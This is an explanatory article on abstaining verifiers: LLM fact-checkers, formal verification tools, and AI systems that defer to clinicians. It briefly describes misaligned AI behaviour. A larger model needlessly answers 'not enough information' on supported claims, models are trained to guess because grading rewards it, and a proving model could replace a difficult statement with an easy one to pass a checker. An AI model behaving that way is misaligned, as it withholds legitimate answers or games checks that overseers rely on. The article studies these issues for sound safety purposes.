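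Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the improvement partly reversed. But the November results are for version 1.1 of the test and no version is given for the September results, so small changes between months may come from the test. The same caution applies to Argon, whose reported rate fell from 15% to 4% in a month.

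### A larger judge that declines more often

AA-Omniscience tests what models remember, but a verifier is usually given the evidence and has to decide whether it is sufficient. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* gave several models the same 300 claims, each with passages that fact-checkers had written for it, mixed with passages about other claims. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information". The 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model gave the right verdict on 186 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on only 156.

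| Outcome | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict, correctly | 153 | 118 |
| Gave a verdict, wrongly | 50 | 28 |
| "Not enough information", correctly | 33 | 38 |
| "Not enough information", wrongly | 60 | 113 |
| No usable reply | 4 | 3 |

The larger model did worse because it declined far more often. According to the paper's abstract, larger models were no more accurate when they did decide, but in this pair the larger model's verdicts were correct somewhat more often, 81% against 75%.

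Whether the 27B model is the worse verifier depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. The study's scoring treats a needless "not enough information" as equal to a wrong verdict. If every such answer instead counts as an abstention with a fixed penalty, the 27B model abstains 58 more times and makes 22 fewer errors, so it is the better choice when an error is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an abstention. In safety-critical work, the ratio is usually much higher.

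One example of the reluctance involved a claim that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage described the incident and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim and called the omission a minor gap. The 27B model answered "not enough information", which followed its instructions literally, since they required evidence for the whole claim. The fact-checkers had marked the claim as supported.

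To test abstention directly, the researchers also removed the relevant passages, leaving only passages about other claims. The 9B model still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the 27B model on 21. The larger model abstained more often both when the evidence was present and when it was missing. This looks more like a general tendency to abstain than a better ability to tell when evidence is sufficient, although an operator could still prefer that tendency.

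Size may not be the cause, because the researchers developed the instructions with the 9B model, compressed all the models to fit on one machine and switched off step-by-step reasoning. They also cite an earlier question-answering study that found the opposite pattern, in which large models answered wrongly when the context was insufficient and small ones abstained. Since it is hard to predict how a larger verifier's abstention will differ, an operator who switches to one has to recalibrate it, as after any other change of model.

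### Asking separately whether a case can be decided

Models sometimes miss a defect because their task is to produce an answer. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models short descriptions of taxpayers and asked for the tax due, or "null" if the facts did not determine it. Four of the models came within 10% of the right amount on 89% to 97% of 91 sound cases.

The researchers then inserted contradictions. In one case, a married couple both "file jointly" and "file separately" in the same year, and the tax depends on which is true. The four accurate models abstained on 0% to 15% of 108 such cases. They returned the amount that had been right before the contradiction, with no warning, on 63% to 76% of the cases.

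When asked in a separate call whether the same facts were sufficient and consistent, the same models reported 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Blocking an answer whenever this second call reported a contradiction raised abstention on the contradictory cases to at least 77% for all four models and lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. Repeating the original question worked less well. Abstaining when three runs disagreed would have caught 11% to 35% of the contradictions, though most of the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary little.

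By contrast, the models almost never returned the original answer when the researchers removed a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, whereas a model given two conflicting facts can continue with either one.

The separate check also has limits. It reported a missing fact in 80% of sound cases, because the descriptions leave out details such as age that a strict reader could ask for. If the system had also abstained on those reports, it would have withheld more than four fifths of its answers to sound cases. The check was useful because the designers acted only on reports of contradictions, which were rarely false. It was weaker where the law left it unclear whether the facts conflicted. A taxpayer who "has a child" but "no dependents" may not be contradicting herself, since a child counts as a dependent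 only under certain conditions, and the four models reported 30% to 59% of those cases.

A verifier therefore needs to do more than recompute a proposed figure, because the recomputation can use the same contradictory inputs and confirm the result. It must also check the inputs for consistency in a separate step.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using the same model for both steps leaves some defects that neither step will catch. A second model might catch them, but only if its errors fall on different cases. The fact-checking study measured this with a quantity called error consistency,

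κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp).

Here *c*obs is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*exp is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. Error consistency is 0 when errors coincide as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always coincide.

Error consistency was 0.78 between the 27B Qwen model and Gemma 4 31B, which come from different developers, but 0.52 between the two Qwen models of different sizes. Whether two models shared a developer was therefore a poor guide to how independent their errors were.

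A second verifier can add much less protection when it tends to make the same errors as the first. Suppose two verifiers each accept or reject a case and are wrong 10% of the time, and the system abstains when they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases, and only those errors get through. With an error consistency of 0.78, they disagree on about 4% of cases and are both wrong on about 8%, so the second verifier removes only about a fifth of the first one's errors.

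In the fact-checking study, though, many of the errors that the two larger models shared were unnecessary abstentions. Of the 27B model's 141 wrong answers, 113 were needless replies of "not enough information". Two verifiers that both abstain too often waste reviewers' time, but this is less dangerous than both accepting the same unsafe decision. Overall error consistency does not distinguish between these cases, so an operator should measure it for false acceptances alone.

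Models also shared errors when they gave definite verdicts. In another part of the study, two models quoted passages for and against a claim, and a third, the auditor, judged each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. A program then derived a verdict or abstained. On claims that the 27B Qwen model had got wrong on its own, this procedure also gave a wrong verdict in 24 of 52 cases with a Qwen auditor and in 32 of 59 with a Gemma auditor. The difference is too small to show that the Gemma auditor was worse, but there is no sign that its errors were more independent of the Qwen model's.

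The paper also summarises earlier research on multiple-choice questions. In one study of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Another study found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a second strong model will catch a smaller share of the first one's errors, although there will be fewer errors to catch.

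### Grading that rewards guessing

Models may guess so readily because most tests reward it. If a correct answer earns a point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. A model that knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions scores 70 if it abstains on the rest. If it guesses instead, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time, it scores 76 on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that training and evaluating models on such scores teaches them to guess, and proposed that tests should penalise errors and state the penalty in the instructions.

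If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention scores zero, then under Chow's rule the model should answer when *p*, its probability of being right, exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty it should always answer, and with a one-point penalty it should answer when *p* exceeds 50%. The AA-Omniscience index uses a one-point penalty, so even a test designed to discourage guessing rewards answers that are barely more likely to be right than wrong. A verifier that should give a verdict only when *p* exceeds 99% needs a penalty of 99 points. Competitions between formal proof tools already subtract far more for a wrong answer than they award for a right one.

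The results on reasoning models fit this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the model Tülu 3 at successive stages of its training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. A carefully worded instruction could increase abstention, but they doubt that instructions enable a model to reason about uncertainty. Tests have also begun to change, and a new index from Artificial Analysis for models that make decisions includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline.

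### Does training improve the choice of cases?

If grading caused the problem, changing the rewards should solve it. Zhang and colleagues examined TruthRL, a training method that gives a model +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They also trained versions that gave +0.5 or −0.5 for abstaining.

A model that responded perfectly to these rewards would answer when 2*p* − 1 exceeds the reward for abstaining, where *p* is its confidence in its answer. It would need to be more than 75% sure at a reward of +0.5, 50% at 0 and 25% at −0.5. Its coverage should therefore rise as the reward for abstaining falls, unless its confidence is between these thresholds on very few questions. In practice, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, and sometimes fell when it should have risen. On one set of trivia questions,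 a 7-billion-parameter model answered 72.7% at +0.5, 72.7% at 0 and 73.9% at −0.5.

The training did reduce errors. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with the original model plus a separate confidence score, with both answering the same share of questions. The best score in this comparison was semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much they differ in meaning. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained, compared with 84.6% of those withheld using semantic entropy and 59.5% of those withheld using a simple score based on the probability of the model's words. The trained models therefore chose their abstentions about as well as semantic entropy did. Their advantage came from the answers they gave, where training corrected more errors than it introduced, a net gain of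 5.1% of the answers.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained small models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. The reward depended only on whether that decision matched the original model's record on the problem over five attempts. They scored the decisions using macro F1, which weights the two choices equally and reaches 1 when every decision is right. On maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.51 to 0.80, and the model could still solve as many problems as before.

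Their experiments also show that a model can abstain at the right rate but on the wrong problems. When the model was instead trained to imitate a stronger model's written explanations, it chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, very close to the 81.8% it was able to solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. The version trained with rewards made the right decision on 87.8%. In Rabanser and Papernot's decomposition, the imitating model's failure would be one of ranking.

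The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues also compared their trained 4-billion-parameter model with external scores. The best of these scores measured agreement among five sampled answers and reached 0.78 on the maths problems, against 0.80 for the trained model. The trained model's own judgement of its limits was therefore about as accurate as the best external score. Training also saved computation, because the model decided before producing any full solution.

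The external score has a practical advantage for a verifier because an operator can move its threshold when errors become more or less harmful, or set it from labelled cases with the methods of Geifman and El-Yaniv. A model trained to abstain comes with one level of coverage. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a score afterwards can make such a model abstain more often but can't recover the answers it already withholds.

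## Why do formal verification tools still answer "unknown"?

A language model can give a verdict without good grounds for it. A formal verification tool should accept a program only when it has proved that the required property holds, and reject it only when it has found a violation. If it can do neither, it answers "unknown". Better tools find more proofs, but mathematics limits what any tool can prove.

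### A program that defeats its verifier

Even a very short program can be very hard to verify. Software for an infusion pump could try every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* above 2, and give an overdose if it ever found that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. The pump would be safe only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Fermat stated the theorem around 1637, and the first proof, from 1995, ran to 129 pages, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude has since written a complete 13-million-line proof that a computer can check.

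A tool with enough mathematics can settle that case. But for any given tool, someone can write a program that it can't judge correctly. Suppose a tool V always finishes and answers either "safe" or "unsafe". The following pump program, P, runs V on a copy of its own text, which a standard construction allows:

```
if V(P) = "safe":
    give an overdose
else:
    stop
```

If V answers "safe", P gives the overdose, so V has made a false acceptance. If V answers "unsafe", P stops without doing harm, so V has made a false rejection. So no tool can always give a verdict and always be right. A real tool can avoid both errors by answering "unknown", after which P stops, or by running forever, in which case P never gets past its first line.

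A second tool might well prove P safe, since it can determine that V answers "unknown" on P. But someone can write a similar program that the second tool cannot decide. Every sound tool that always finishes must therefore abstain on some programs, though different tools may abstain on different ones.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Henry Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. So no tool that checks for such a property can be sound, always finish and decide every case at once. Designers of verifiers usually give up deciding every case, while designers of bug-finding tools often give up soundness.

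Strictly, these theorems apply only to programs with unlimited memory. A real device has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle examine them all. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so an exhaustive search is of little practical use.

### How approximation leads to "unknown"

Since tools can't follow every possible run of a program, many of them over-approximate. They calculate a set of outcomes that is certain to include every outcome the program can produce, and may include some it can't. If every outcome in the set is safe, the program is safe.

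Suppose a pump holds 10 millilitres of a drug. Its program sets *given* to some amount between 0 and 10, then sets *left* to 10 − *given*. The tool has to prove that *given* + *left* never exceeds 10. One simple method, interval analysis, records only the lowest and highest value of each variable. Both variables lie between 0 and 10, so the method can show only that their sum lies between 0 and 20. The sum is always 10, but the method does not record how the two variables are related.

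A tool that reported a violation here would raise a false alarm. A tool that first searches for an actual value of *given* that breaks the limit will find none and answer "unknown".

The tool could also divide the range of *given* into *n* equal pieces and check each one separately. That lowers the upper limit on the sum to 10 + 10/*n*, so 1,000 pieces give 10.01. If *given* can be any real number, no finite number of pieces brings the limit down to 10. A method that tracks the equation *given* + *left* = 10 answers the question immediately, but tracking relations between variables takes more time and memory, and the tool has to find the right relation.

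### How often the leading tools abstain

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests such tools every year on programs with known answers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the latest round, which had 36,402 tasks for C programs. Each task pairs a program with a property, such as never accessing invalid memory or always terminating. A tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

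A tool earns 2 points for a correct "true" (the property holds) and loses 32 for a wrong one. It earns 1 point for a correct "false" and loses 16 for a wrong one. Answering "unknown" or running out of time scores zero. Each penalty is 16 times the reward, so under Chow's rule a tool should answer "true" or "false" only when it is more than 94.1% (16/17) sure of being right. The corresponding threshold on the AA-Omniscience index is 50%.

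The table gives the results of the three highest-ranked tools. In many categories a tool must supply a "witness", evidence that a separate program can check, and a correct answer scores no points unless a checker confirms it. The last column covers all other outcomes, including timeouts, crashes and unusable witnesses.

| Tool | Correct and confirmed | Correct, unconfirmed | False alarms | Wrong proofs | Undecided |
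|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 | 19,106 (52%) |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 | 13,836 (38%) |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 | 19,892 (55%) |

Selective risk, the share of answers that were wrong, was 0.06% for UAutomizer, which answered 48% of the tasks (its coverage), 0.02% for CPAchecker at 62% coverage, and 0.03% for Symbiotic at 45%. UAutomizer ranked above CPAchecker because the overall score weights the six categories equally, whatever their size. These tools make very few errors, but they leave 38% to 55% of the tasks undecided.

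The error rates would probably be higher on unfamiliar programs, because the tasks are public and the organisers let teams test their tools on them and fix bugs before the final run.

Most of these tools aim to be sound, but they can still produce wrong proofs if they have bugs or interpret a program differently from the people who wrote the task. Beyer and Strejček call a clear formal definition of what programs mean "painfully missing" for C and Java. JBMC, which won the Java contest, gave 13 wrong proofs among its 1,362 verdicts, about 1%.

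Realistic software was harder to verify. On 4,394 tasks from device drivers, system utilities and similar code, the winner, Mopsa, made no errors but left 56% undecided. One group of 836 tasks came from Intel's TDX Module, which is security-critical firmware. According to the results page of SV-COMP (2026), the best score on that group was 71 out of a possible 1,014, and 15 of the 25 tools scored zero.

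The same page shows how a tool that rarely abstains can raise thousands of false alarms. Infer, an older entry that the organisers ran again, scored −104,028 on a group of 6,789 tasks in which the property always holds. A tool can lose points in such a group only by raising false alarms, at 16 points each, so Infer must have raised at least 6,502.

### When the search is finite but too long

Some questions are decidable, but the tool runs out of time, as often happens when verifying a neural network. A typical task is to determine whether changing each pixel of one image, such as a photograph of a stop sign, by up to a small amount could alter the network's answer. A proof that it could not covers every image within those limits, but not a photograph of the same sign from another angle. It also does not show that the original answer was right.

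Many networks consist of units that output zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, whichever is larger. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. Interval analysis bounds each unit between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output at 2. If the safety limit is 1.5, the tool returns "unknown". If the tool instead analyzes positive and negative *x* separately, one unit is zero in each case, so the output is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

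The number of such cases is finite, so a tool with unlimited time could always decide. But *n* units can require up to 2ⁿ cases, so 100 units could require about 10³⁰. Practical tools use tighter approximations to avoid most of the splitting, and return "unknown" for an image if they reach the time limit before deciding.

This problem is closely related to 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Tools that check programs up to a fixed number of steps often translate their question into a problem of this kind. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that the hardest cases of 3-SAT take exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof.

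The refutation removes a reason to think that the hardest finite checks must take exponential time, and it may eventually lead to faster tools, but it does not make those checks fast. A hypothetical algorithm that took 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 1,000 variables it would still need about 10^30 steps, or roughly 50 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Existing tools already solve many practical cases far faster than the worst case suggests.

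Undecidability is unaffected, because the argument about P never mentions how long V takes. V could answer instantly and P would still defeat it.

### Proofs written by AI

In the pump example, the tool failed because it was missing one fact, the equation *given* + *left* = 10. Once someone suggests the equation, confirming it takes a line of algebra. Engineers have long supplied such facts by hand, using programs called proof assistants, such as Rocq and Lean. The work is slow. The verified C compiler CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), and the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years.

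AI has greatly reduced the labor this work takes. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software company Galois, describes an engineer's first attempt at such proofs with Claude Code, which could complete many complex steps but still needed an expert as "project manager". In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

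Anthropic and Theorem started with existing fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many generated inputs to find crashes, and turned them into statements to prove. For 239 tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proof covers all of these inputs, which a fuzz test only samples.

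Attempting a proof can also turn an "unknown" into a rejection. Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). But a failed attempt does not by itself show that a program is faulty, because the model may have missed a valid proof.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), far more than people could review. A small program can check them mechanically instead, because each step in a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking a proof takes no ingenuity, though finding one may take a lot, just as it is much easier to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to find the factors of 8,633. Kleppmann (2025) therefore argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if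 a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

The model must not be able to change the statement it is proving, or it could replace a difficult statement with an easy one and submit a valid proof of that. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that accepts a proof only if Lean's core checker confirms it against a specification that the model's human supervisors have approved. Their AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

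### What a proof leaves open

Those trusted lines matter because a proof shows only that a stated property holds in a stated model of the world. The property may be too weak. For example, a pump program that gives ten times the right dose and then exits normally satisfies a no-crash specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such mistakes, known as logic bugs, rarely trigger the failures automated tools can detect. For some software a stronger specification already exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. But no comparable document defines every correct decision by a self-driving car or a payment agent.

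The model of the hardware and operating system may also be wrong, or may describe a different machine from the one in use. Anthropic's proofs apply to RISC-V processors with one particular version of the standard C library, but most people run the verified libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different version. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, and Leip (2026) set out to address it in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

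Leip's team proved a security property for a complete program on an x86 processor. The proof covers the compiled machine code, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate it. It assumes, among other things, one specific processor, an operating system that always grants the program's memory requests, and no interference from outside. The proven property also allows the program to crash during start-up, which may be harmless in a file converter but not in a ventilator. A user would learn that such a crash is allowed only by reading the exact statement of the property.

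The checker itself could contain a bug. Designers reduce this risk by keeping it small and using the same one for many proofs, so that the effort of examining it pays off repeatedly. Larger checkers do make mistakes. In SV-COMP, the best checker of correctness witnesses wrongly confirmed 11 of them, out of about 74,000 it judged correctly. (The organisers decided which witnesses were right partly by a vote among the checkers, so these counts are not exact.)

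Faulty assumptions have caused real failures in verified software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. One was in Chapar, which stores copies of data on several computers. Its proof was valid but assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice. The software sent its messages over UDP, which can deliver duplicates, and these could make the copies inconsistent. Most of the assumptions behind the 16 bugs concerned the boundary between verified and unverified code.

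Operators can turn some assumptions into checks that run before the program relies on them. A server can refuse any file of 64 megabytes or more, and Chapar could have numbered its messages and discarded duplicates. In both cases the system abstains or corrects the input when the proof does not cover it. Other assumptions, such as that the processor follows its published rules, are much harder to check while the system runs, so the safety case has to address the doubt that remains about them.

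## What happens to the cases a verifier hands over?

A proof tool's "unknown" leaves an engineer with a program that may or may not be safe, and a classifier's abstention leaves a doctor with a scan that the software could not classify confidently. Whether the abstention prevents any harm depends on who decides next, how well they decide, and what the system does in the meantime.

### Learning to defer

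An ordinary abstaining verifier abstains based only on its own chance of error. The deferral rule derived earlier also depends on *e*, the reviewer's chance of error on the same case, and designers can train a verifier to take it into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called this "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. Their training examples include the reviewer's decision as well as the right answer. Training penalizes the model for its own error if it keeps a case and for the reviewer's error if it passes the case on.

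Suppose a model detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If it handed over cases whenever its confidence was low, it would pass these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide them itself. It should also hand over some cases on which it is fairly confident, if they involve an illness the doctor knows well. Madras and colleagues proved that abstaining at a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule, is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is always the same.

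If all errors are equally bad and review is free, the rule reduces to deferring whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the verifier to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train a classifier to follow this rule.

They add one output, "defer", to the classifier's usual list of answers. The outputs are probabilities that sum to 1. The loss on each training example is

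−log(probability of the right answer) − *I* · log(probability of "defer"),

where *I* is 1 if the reviewer got the example right and 0 otherwise. The average loss is lowest when each answer's output equals its true probability divided by 1 + *R*, and the "defer" output equals *R*/(1 + *R*), where *R* is the reviewer's chance of being right. If the best verdict has an 80% chance of being right and the reviewer 90%, the two outputs are 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47. "Defer" is larger, so the verifier hands the case over.

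A designer could instead train a classifier alone, train a separate model to predict when the reviewer is right, and compare their outputs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the same policy. A limited classifier does better learning both tasks together, because it can concentrate on the cases the reviewer gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag compared the approaches on small photographs. They drew the reviewer's answers from those of human annotators, who were right 95.2% of the time overall. The annotators' accuracy on deferred images can be calculated from the other figures.

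| Approach | Coverage | Classifier's accuracy on images it kept | Annotators' accuracy on deferred images | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 79.5% | 96.1% | about 91% | 95.1% |
| Trained together | 51.7% | 99.2% | about 93% | 96.3% |

With separate training, the whole system was no more accurate than the annotators working alone. The deferred images were also harder than average for people. The annotators misclassified 4.8% of all images, but about 7% to 9% of those the classifiers deferred.

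Deferral can also make a system less fair than either of its parts. In a test on offensive language, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 44.9 points. With a different simulated reviewer, who made more errors on the other tweets, the combined gap was 15.1 points. An operator therefore has to measure each group's error rates on the output of the whole system.

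### Deferral in medical imaging

A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually cannot retrain it. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022; final paper 2023) therefore built CoDoC, a system that needs only confidence scores from the software. CoDoC learns from the score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis in past cases. For each score, it estimates whether the software or the clinicians would do better, given a chosen balance between missed disease and false alarms. It defers to the clinicians at the scores where it estimates they would do better.

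The estimates need smoothing because cancers are rare. The UK breast screening data used to fit CoDoC contained 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers, so many different thresholds fitted the data equally well, and some would have failed on new cases.

The table gives results for 25,856 other women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system cleared. In the UK, two readers assess each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary.

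| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The AI was worse than the two readers on both measures, but adding it improved the result because the AI and the readers made mistakes on different women. In the last row, CoDoC raises about 200 fewer false alarms than the two readers and finds about the same number of cancers. When set to find more cancers, it finds about 14 more but raises roughly 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues call the resulting specificity "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is generous for a screening programme.

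CoDoC cut the number of human readings by 66%. In tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three commercial AI systems. But for two others, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral policy based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results.

A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested a similar idea on 41,469 past mammograms, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The AI estimated the probability of cancer and, separately, its own uncertainty. It decided alone on the 38% of examinations where it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The system would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists reading everything, and recalled almost the same share of women.

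Cancer was about equally common in the certain and uncertain groups, at 9.8 and 8.6 per 1,000. The radiologists therefore received mammograms that were hard for the AI, not ones that were especially likely to show cancer. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have their mammograms handed over.

Studies of other diseases often report only the errors that the software avoids. In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system called TRUECAM distinguished two types of lung cancer in tissue slides. It abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than four, compared with 14 for the original model. Part of that reduction in errors came from a better model. At a stricter setting, an intermediate version without TRUECAM's filter for ambiguous parts of a slide was wrong in 1.9% of its definite answers and for about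 one patient in 100 overall. These figures imply that it gave a definite answer for only about half of the patients.

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy on brain scans at 95% coverage, up from about 96.3% at full coverage. By subtraction, the model would have been wrong on roughly a third of the scans it deferred. A radiologist who misread a smaller share of those scans would improve overall accuracy (the break-even figure in the earlier 10,000-case example was 21%). The paper recommends studying how radiologists respond to the deferrals, and *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* recommends the same for endoscopy.

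### How people respond to an abstention

CoDoC's evaluation and the Dutch study combined an AI's output with decisions that radiologists had already made in their normal work. This method assumes that radiologists would decide the same way after learning that the AI had abstained. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure.

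Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. Clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of an AI's predictions or only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was withheld or would have been.

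| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Seeing the wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate than they were alone, an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Withholding those predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Another possibility is that the predictions still on screen drew attention away from the missing one.

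The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may have contributed to the difference, although if clinicians had generally become less careful, unneeded treatments would probably have increased too. For acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one. A hospital that used the clinicians' unaided miss rate to decide when to defer would use 31% when the relevant figure was 42%.

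A short survey also cannot show the effects of fatigue. These clinicians spent about 20 minutes on nine cases, whereas a reviewer in a hospital or a payments company may face hard cases all day. Operators need to measure *e* on deferred cases under reviewers' actual working conditions, including at the end of a shift.

A person and an AI can also do worse together than the better of them does alone. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways for physicians and an AI to share the task of finding acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, on chest X-rays. Physicians alone were 80.8% accurate and the AI alone was 84.7% accurate. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI went first and deferred to a physician if uncertain, but 82.4%, below the AI alone, when the physician went first and deferred to the AI if uncertain.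 The margins of error overlap, but the order matters in principle because a physician who goes first keeps the cases on which they are confident and wrong.

Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, also let an AI help settle the cases that radiologists had marked as uncertain. In one version, which used the more serious of the two opinions, sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 83.9% and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%, compared with unaided reading by four radiologists with two to five years' experience of mammography. This comparison does not show that the radiologists improved on the AI.

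### Showing reviewers less

One remedy for automation bias is blind review, in which the reviewer decides before seeing the verifier's result. In the screening programme described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case goes to a consensus meeting if either radiologist finds it suspicious or if the AI gives it the highest risk score. The radiologists see the AI's findings only at that meeting. The AI's result can therefore add cases to the discussion but can't lead a radiologist to dismiss a suspicion during the first reading. The drawback is that two people still have to read every mammogram.

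Blind review could also address the problem Jabbour and colleagues found, if it hides the abstention as well as the prediction. An operator can mix deferred and ordinary cases in one queue, so reviewers don't know which cases the verifier deferred. Adding some cases with known answers would also show how often reviewers are wrong. Both measures take reviewing time, and neither works if reviewers need to know what the verifier could not establish, such as which document was missing.

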